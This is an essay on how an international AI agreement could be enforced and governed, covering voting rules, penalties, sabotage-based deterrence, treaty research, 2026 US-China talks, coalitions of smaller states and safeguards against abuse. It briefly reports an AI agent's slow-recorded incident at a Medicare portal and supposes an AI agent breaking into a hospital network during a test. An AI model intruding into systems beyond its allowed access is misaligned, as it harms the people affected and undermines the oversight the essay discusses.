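An AI agreement could make findings harder to block by letting them stand unless members voted to overturn them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a strong version of this rule. When a panel decides a dispute, its ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But a determined state can still obstruct the process. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, which left the WTO's appeals body unable to work from December 2019. A state that loses a case can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to this body, which has no judges.

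An AI agreement would need to at least bar a state under suspicion from voting on its own case. The MIRI draft does not bar the United States or China from doing so.

### Penalties

A penalty deters cheating if its size, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is greater than the gain. Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a state and inspectors catch half of all cheats. The penalty must then exceed 20. If inspectors use three independent methods that each catch half, they will catch 87.5% of cheats, and a penalty of about 11.5 will be enough. Better verification therefore lets members agree on milder penalties. Inspectors will catch fewer cheats than this if a state can defeat all three methods at once, for example by moving the project to a secret base.

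The easiest penalty to impose is publicity, which mainly hurts governments that want investors or allies to trust them. An organisation can also take away a member's votes or benefits. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), for example, suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of the war in Ukraine. Such penalties have little effect on a state that no longer values the organisation.

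Market exclusion and wider economic sanctions hurt the offending state more, but they also hurt companies and consumers in the states that impose them. Denying a state new chips is more targeted, but it does not disable the chips it already has. Members could also threaten to stop following the rules themselves. This might deter a state that benefits from everyone else's restraint, but carrying out the threat would restart the race.

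Most of these penalties would be slow compared with AI development. Arvonia's training run took 100 days. If the organisation gave the government six months to correct a breach before closing markets to it, the developer could finish the model and start using it within that time. A state that expected the model to give it a decisive military lead might not care about later sanctions.

Technical controls could act faster. Chips could require a licence that members renewed regularly, and would stop working if members refused to renew it. Whoever controlled the licences could switch off another country's AI industry, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

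### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a threat that needs no organisation or vote. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who headed the AI company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States could start with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. If every government expected sabotage, none would risk trying to gain sole control.

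*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, says such a regime could emerge by default. The regime might also support an agreement, since a state could let inspectors in to show rivals they had no reason to attack. But without an agreement, each government would judge for itself whether a rival had gone too far.

That makes mistakes likely. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips and prepare to attack, when China only wants to expand its cloud services. Officials could also miss a breakthrough that needs few chips. The efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American policymakers in January 2025. The spying needed to watch a rival could also help a state steal the rival's methods and catch up.

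Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose one large data centre in 100 hosts a dangerous secret project. An intelligence agency spots 90% of such projects but wrongly suspects 5% of the harmless centres. About 85% of the centres it suspects would then be harmless. If inspections cut the proportion of harmless centres wrongly suspected from 5% to 0.5%, about 35% of the suspected centres would still be harmless, an alarming error rate if states respond with missile strikes.

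MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that there is no clear limit on AI development that states could monitor, and questions whether rivals would believe the threats. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shows that the argument depends partly on what China expects to happen if the United States develops superintelligence first. If Chinese leaders expected only to lose some business, they would have little reason to risk a war.

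In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by arguing that a superpower would not stand by while a rival gained an overwhelming advantage. They think states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so states should adopt measures that make the situation more stable. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, though a weaker reason to rely on it.

Military attacks can also make compliance harder to verify, as they did in Iran. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the IAEA board's vote in June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them nine days later. The attacks did heavy damage, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify where its enriched uranium was. An attack on a data centre could likewise leave the attackers knowing less than before, because someone might already have copied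 the model.

### What research on treaties has found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gives some of the broadest evidence on whether penalties help. According to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. They combined the results of the 82 better studies statistically. Mathieu Poirier, another member of the team, told Nautilus that the evidence covered 53 treaties.

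Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The team found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. Some may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, possibly because repressive governments gained praise for joining and faced few consequences for breaking it.

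The team also compared ways of holding states to account in treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms, such as fines or expulsion, were the only design choice that seemed to make these treaties more effective. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, without enforcement, new treaties outside trade and finance "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

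This is bad news for an AI treaty that relies on inspections and published reports. It is more encouraging for one that ties safety to trade in chips, though nobody knows whether such a treaty would work like a trade treaty. When a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners can raise tariffs in return, but other countries have no equally natural response when one skips a safety test.

The team had published its plan to compare policy areas and enforcement mechanisms in a protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, before doing the analysis. This makes it less likely that the researchers tried many comparisons and reported only the striking ones, but the evidence has other limits.

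The studies in the review measured very different things, such as trade flows and child labour. To combine them, the review converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 10%, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points, and another cuts it by 2%, with an uncertainty of 0.5 points. The first scores 2 and the second scores 4, although the first cut pollution by five times as much. The review is therefore better evidence of how clearly the studies detected an effect than of how large the effect was.

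Another problem is that states choose which treaties to join. A country that already plans to cut pollution may sign a pollution treaty, which then appears to have caused the cut. The political scientist Jana von Stein raised this problem in 2005. In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins agreed that the problem was real but argued that a treaty can both attract willing states and change their behaviour. The same problem affects the finding on enforcement, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to keep.

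Researchers also struggle to measure the effects of treaties that almost every country has joined, because few non-members are left for comparison. Few people doubt that the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, worked. It restricted trade with non-members, so its success fits the finding on enforcement better than the finding on policy areas.

### Why states break their promises

Scholars disagreed about penalties long before this review. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states keep most of their promises most of the time, and that failures usually occur because the text was ambiguous, the state lacked the money or staff to carry it out, or the required changes took years. Sanctions are expensive and hard to apply consistently, so the Chayeses preferred clearer rules, open reporting, technical help and persuasion.

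Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was probably high because most treaties required little that states would not have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it required a large change in behaviour. States can gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need heavier penalties. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with deep ones.

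An AI agreement could be shallow or deep, depending on how much it requires governments to give up. A government that already wants to know about accidents gives up little by sharing incident reports, and might fail to share them only because its regulator is short of staff. Stopping its best developer from training a new model would require it to give up much more, and technical help would not remove the temptation to cheat.

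ICAO's safety audits offer some support for the Chayeses. The agency has audited all its members since 1999. Its auditors use a standard list of questions about each country's laws, inspectors, licences and accident inquiries. The average share of satisfactory answers worldwide has been around two-thirds in recent years. Many of the lowest scores belong to poor countries that cannot afford enough trained inspectors, a shortage that threats alone would not fix.

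But countries have often improved fastest when their airlines were losing business. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and lifted the last restrictions in 2018, shortly after Indonesia's audit score had risen from about 50% to about 80%. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. It also sent experts to help Mexico's regulator, and restored the top rating in September 2023. The penalty gave Mexico a reason to act and the experts helped it do so, which suggests that both sides of the argument were partly right.

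Aviation is a fairly easy case, though. Poor airline supervision endangers a government's own citizens, so the government has reasons to improve even without foreign pressure. Money laundering is a harder case, because banks and property dealers can make good profits from dirty money while most of the victims live abroad.

The FATF checks whether each country has adopted its 40 recommendations and, separately, how well the country achieves 11 practical results. It also publishes a "grey list" of countries under review. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

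This kind of pressure seems to change laws. In a 2022 review, the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, compared with 36% in 2012. That supports Downs and his colleagues, although the lists cannot explain all of the improvement, since most countries were not on them. The same review found that countries were much less successful at preventing money laundering. Governments can pass a law quickly to escape a list, but they need years to train the people who enforce it, which is the problem the Chayeses described. Some governments have also used the rules as an excuse to harass charities and critics.

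An AI organisation that kept its own lists would have to check more than whether a country had passed the right law. Its auditors could ask how many models the regulator had itself tested, how often it had found a problem and whether it had ever stopped a training run.

The lists have had much less effect on Iran and on North Korea, which has been on the blacklist since 2011. Both were already largely cut off from international banking, so they had little more to lose. An AI organisation would have similar trouble influencing a rich state that did not need foreign chips or customers.

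## Which states take part and who holds the power

The United States and China host most frontier developers, and they are also the states an international organisation would find hardest to punish. If the organisation left them out, its rules would not cover most of the laboratories it was meant to control. If the two governments ran it alone, it could cover nearly all of those laboratories, but about 190 other states would be affected by decisions they had no part in making.

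### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the September summit, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI due to meet in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

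Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

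On 19 November, shortly before the Shenzhen talks, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Daily Sabah reports that he also called the technology "almost completely good", but said some bad elements needed careful management. In the talks, Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, and the only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and no outcome from the AI dialogue.

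Bessent's later announcement about military AI is hard to assess. He said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. But neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. They also have not explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. By contrast, in November 2024 the White House published an understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

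| Subject | Status after the Shenzhen summit |
|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments announced it in September, with few details |
| AI dialogue | Both governments announced it in September |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent said he expected it |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said the presidents had agreed, but not in writing |
| Human control of AI in general | Xi called for it |
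| Global rules for developers | Trump rejected them |

Trump's two positions are compatible because an international regulator would limit American developers and a channel for warnings would not. In September he also said he did not want to share technology with China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He put the American lead at between one and two years, well above ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months. A lead that long could equally be a reason to slow down, since the United States would have more time to do so before China caught up.

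### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network during a test. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers and cannot tell whether it is an accident or an attack. A quick message from Washington could stop them from retaliating.

The US government must know about the break-in before it can send the message. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what its agent had done at the Medicare portal, and the United States has no federal law on frontier AI that requires developers to report such an event. California's law may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody. The channel therefore depends on the kind of national rule the limits-first camp wants, which would require developers to monitor their agents and report what they find to the government. China's provider rules leave a similar gap because they exclude research that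 has not led to a public service.

When one state calls another with a warning, someone also has to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreement could name the offices on each side, require a reply within a few hours and set a schedule for test calls. It could also state that a warning is not an admission of guilt, since officials who expected to be punished for every mistake they reported would have a reason to keep quiet.

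Even a channel that worked perfectly would serve only two states. If the hospital were in Kenya, the Kenyan government would have no right to a warning.

### The G20 in Miami

The United States also planned to press a larger group, the G20 forum of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). A White House official announced the plan before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina on 1 September. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and safety.

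The G20 cannot pass laws, but during the financial crisis in 2009 its leaders founded the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators. Stan points out that the board's chair told G20 finance ministers, in the same week as the American announcement, that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. A similar board for AI could compare national rules and publish the gaps without any power over developers, but the American position would rule out even that.

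The G20 leaders' summit is due on 14 and 15 December 2026 at a golf resort that Trump's family owns near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Its three priorities are AI innovation, deregulation and energy. The hosts have not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who normally attend, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20* (2026). They have cut 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. A summit with these priorities is very unlikely to create a new AI body. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be central to the discussions.

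### The Paris declaration

Other governments have started without the two leading powers, the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together governments and AI companies in a remote meeting, where they announced a joint declaration on AI safety. Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain were among the first governments to endorse it, according to Global News. Finland also supported it. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral (Libnanews, 2026). Neither outlet names the American or Chinese government as a signatory.

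Developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Their evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and results that are safe to publish would go into a public directory. A standard format would let readers compare different companies' models. The signatories also want early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and laws that protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage.

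The French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He is right about enforcement, but the declaration also includes promises by American developers about their own conduct, which an agreement among those governments alone could not include. If the developers keep those promises, Japan's safety institute could learn about a risk without waiting for the US government to report it.

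The American government could stop AI companies from keeping promises to warn other governments early. Anthropic obeyed the June order to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, and a company that had promised the French government an early warning would presumably also obey an American order to keep the information secret.

### What a coalition could demand

States that buy AI have some power over the companies that sell it. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in annual sales, keeps half as profit and makes 25% of its sales in a coalition of smaller states. If the coalition required a test that cost $200 million a year, the developer would pay for it to protect $3.75 billion of profit. If a single country with 1% of its sales required the same test, the developer would do better to leave, because the test would cost more than the $150 million of profit it made there.

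If the coalition demanded that the developer stop releasing new models anywhere, the developer might lose most of its $15 billion profit by complying, so it would rather lose the coalition's customers. Coalitions without the United States and China can therefore probably obtain tests and reports from American and Chinese companies, but they have little chance of forcing a long pause.

The developer's home government might also retaliate. A testing rule that mainly affected American companies could provoke threats like those the US government made over the shipping framework. Coalition members would need to agree beforehand how to share the losses from retaliation, or the most exposed members would drop out first.

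Some middle powers, meaning states with influence but without the resources of a superpower, also control essential inputs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In principle, the Dutch government could allow sales of these machines only to states that regulated AI properly. But the United States has used its leverage, including control over American parts and technology, to limit ASML's sales to China. The Dutch government would find it very hard to use the machines as leverage against American companies.

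Emrys Schoemaker, of the Geneva Graduate Institute, thinks poorer states should pool their resources, because otherwise each will have to choose between an American patron and a Chinese one. He recommends shared computing centres and joint purchasing, so that many governments negotiate as one large customer. A joint purchaser could require safety tests in its contracts, which would bind the seller without a treaty. African states created an AI council in November 2025, but the $60 billion fund announced earlier that year has paid out very little.

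As Schoemaker acknowledges, the strategy depends on the technology. A group of buyers can threaten to switch to open-weight models if those models stay close to the frontier. If the best closed models pull far ahead, that threat weakens and the group will have to accept more of the seller's terms. Cheap open models would give these states more bargaining power, but they would also make it harder for any coalition to control dangerous capabilities.

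### Pax Silica

The United States does support some kinds of joint institution. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group that coordinates the supply of chips, computing power and critical minerals. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are among its members. Schoemaker says that membership depends on political alignment and that the arrangement already affects who may buy compute.

This gives members a collective capacity to secure supply chains. They can compare information about shortages, plan investments and coordinate restrictions, but they do not have to test models or report accidents to join. A state with no AI regulator could qualify because it has good relations with Washington and useful minerals.

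The same group could support a safety agreement. If its members sold advanced chips only to states with competent regulators, they would provide the enforcement that Belfield's chip agreement requires. The United States would then have to choose buyers by their safety records instead of their loyalty. It would also have to accept checks on its own developers if it expected other states to regard the rule as fair, but it has so far not offered to make either change.

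### Whether to design institutions in advance

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the incidents of 2026, Anton Leicht argues that most work on treaties and agencies for AI is wasted. He thinks the obstacle is a lack of political will, which clever design cannot replace.

Leicht argues that most international agreements "would be a farce" without the United States, which builds most frontier models and controls much of the compute supply. Yet the United States has little reason to join one, since it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes. If China led an agreement, American suspicion would keep other states from joining. Middle powers know less about AI than the governments they want to restrain, and their proposals can look like attempts to catch up. Verification would also expose secrets that the United States and China guard closely.

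Timing is also a problem because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. Negotiators might begin with consumer protection, and two years later their heads of government might treat the same technology as a military asset and reopen every compromise. Leicht says this happened to the EU AI Act, which began as a technical product law and almost collapsed once AI became politically important.

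Leicht expects agreements to follow a shock and to address one narrow danger. His examples are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which came when the naval race had become too expensive for Britain, and the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. He therefore thinks experts should prepare short, separate measures that exhausted leaders could adopt at a late-night crisis meeting, and explain AI to likely mediators such as Switzerland and Qatar. He admits that crisis diplomacy can go badly, as it did at Versailles in 1919.

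The events of 2026 fit much of this. Two months after the Hugging Face breach, the United States and China agreed on a narrow channel for incidents that covers only the two of them. But events have undercut Leicht's claim that middle powers care less about AI, since 20 states signed the Call for Control and several of them joined the Paris declaration.

His example of Iran also supports the other side. The 2015 deal required inspectors who could enter Iranian plants, and it used the IAEA's inspectorate, which had existed for decades. If governments had needed to recruit and train new inspectors during the crisis, they could have offered one another much less.

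The response to the Chernobyl accident shows the same combination of shock and preparation. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radioactivity on 28 April 1986, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. In September, states adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents with cross-border effects, and it took effect in October. The negotiators worked at the IAEA and started from voluntary guidelines that it had published in 1985. The accident may have spared them years of argument, but they would probably have needed much longer than five months without the agency and its guidelines.

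Relying only on reaction also risks acting too late. Most governments can still negotiate after an accident that contaminates a region, but they might not be able to if an AI system permanently escaped human control. Leicht's advice works best for dangers that come with survivable warnings, and nobody knows whether the worst dangers from AI will come with them.

His point about changing priorities is a stronger objection to a detailed treaty than to a procedure for revising rules. An AI body with a small remit and a workable voting rule could adjust its tests as governments learned more, much as the Montreal Protocol's members adjusted their limits, but it would still need governments that wanted to join.

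### The cost of too many declarations

Leicht doubts that governments can build strong institutions in time, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, worries about the weak ones they keep building. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he compares declarations to money. If a central bank prints more money while the economy produces no more goods, each note buys less. Similarly, if governments issue more declarations without more power to enforce them, each declaration has less influence on what people do.

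Floridi thinks the warnings at AI summits have always been about real dangers, but companies and officials learn to ignore them because nothing happens afterward. People who follow the subject become cynical, while the wider public assumes that somebody is in charge, so pressure for real regulation falls. Companies that prefer weak rules also benefit, since they can choose the forum that suits them and point to their signatures as evidence of responsibility.

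He does not object to all voluntary agreements. Some lead towards law, as decades of data protection guidelines did in Europe, while others take its place. To tell them apart, he asks whether a text has:

- a review or expiry date
- a timetable for a binding agreement
- specific tasks for named actors
- some duty to monitor or report

He judges that the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi were substitutes for law. The OECD's AI principles do better because its members already had a system for reviewing one another.

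By this test, the November 2026 declaration from Paris improves on Bletchley. It gives developers specific tasks, and its public directory would be a weak form of reporting. But without a timetable, the declaration could easily go unimplemented.

Floridi says he would be refuted by evidence that declarations had made binding agreements more likely, and the Seoul summit provides a little of it. Developers promised there in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring its largest developers to do so. The voluntary promise may have made the law easier to pass, because companies could hardly call a duty impossible when they had already accepted it. But this is a law in one American state, not an agreement between countries, so it supports starting with national rules more than it supports summit diplomacy.

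Floridi also considers the objection that governance of any new field starts out disorganized. Nuclear governance, for example, took from 1945 to 1968 to produce both the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He answers that AI changes within months, and that the actors best able to organize its governance benefit most from the disorder. The 1985 guidelines on nuclear accidents suggest a less pessimistic conclusion, since a voluntary text can go unused until an accident makes governments want it. That is a reason to write fewer declarations and make each precise enough to turn into law.

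### A voice for states without frontier developers

An institution can base its claim to legitimacy, the right to make rules for others, on its members' consent, a fair procedure or good results. An AI agency run by the United States and China alone might still produce good results. A joint decision that kept a dangerous model from escaping would protect Barbados as well as California.

Many decisions would be less clear. Suppose the two governments delayed a group of advanced models for two years to allow more safety research. The delay would reduce everyone's risk but might also postpone new medicines. A country with many malaria patients and few computers could reasonably weigh these effects differently from a country afraid of losing a military lead. Scientists can estimate both effects, but they cannot decide for a country how much risk to accept in exchange for earlier medicines.

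The Antarctic Treaty is a precedent for admitting more states to a small group. Twelve states signed it in 1959 and limited decision-making to members that did substantial research there. In the early 1980s, Malaysia and other developing countries complained at the UN that a few states were managing a continent that belonged to everyone. Brazil and India gained full decision-making rights in 1983, and China did in 1985. The group survived by admitting some of the states that might have led the opposition, though countries that could not afford polar research still had no vote. An AI body that gave votes only to states with frontier developers would exclude far more people.

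Schoemaker thinks the UN's main advantage is that states can take part without choosing a bloc. By contrast, he describes a standards body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July. American industry would fund the body, Washington would oversee it, and it would test frontier models before they reached the American market. Foreign users might be safer, but their governments would have no say in which dangers the body tested for.

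Giving each state one vote may also be unfair. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have as much voting power as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and some governments in the majority would not represent their own citizens. The double majority described earlier addresses part of this problem by requiring support from both host states and other states.

Votes also matter less to a government that cannot use the technology. The Montreal Protocol has a fund for developing countries, and an AI agreement could similarly reserve some computing time for its poorer members or guarantee them access to models that had passed the tests. Richer states would have to keep paying for this after the treaty was signed. If they stopped, poorer members would lose what they had received in exchange for accepting the restrictions.

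### Guarding against abuse

If an international body were strong enough to stop a reckless government, states would have reason to try to control it. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, led a campaign to remove its director-general, José Bustani, well before the end of his term. Members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back. The head of an AI inspectorate would need a fixed term, narrow grounds for dismissal and funding that no single large member could suddenly withdraw.

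If an AI body could ban a researcher from working or a company from buying chips, it should also offer them an independent review from the beginning, with a deadline short enough to be useful. In 2001 the UN Security Council had states freeze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of financing terrorism, without first letting him see or answer the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the European measure against him in 2008, and the next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. The UN removed him from its sanctions list in 2012.

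Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any remote shutdown of chips, which would guard against a different abuse. Suppose seven officials from different countries hold keys and decide independently, each with a 10% chance of approving an abusive order and an 80% chance of approving a justified one.

| Who must approve | Abusive orders that pass | Justified orders that pass |
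|---|---|---|
| One official, acting alone | 10% | 80% |
| Any four of seven | 0.3% | 97% |
| All seven | Almost none | 21% |

Requiring four of seven approvals prevents more abuse than trusting one person, and it allows more of the intended shutdowns. Requiring all seven prevents nearly all abuse, but it would block most of the shutdowns the system exists to carry out.

The benefit disappears if the officials do not decide independently. If four of the seven always follow the same government, that government alone decides, and the figures return to those in the first row. Members could reduce this risk by choosing key-holders from both host states and states without frontier developers, and by requiring at least one approval from each group. They would also have to stop one government from pressuring the others, which is difficult when several depend on it for chips or defence.
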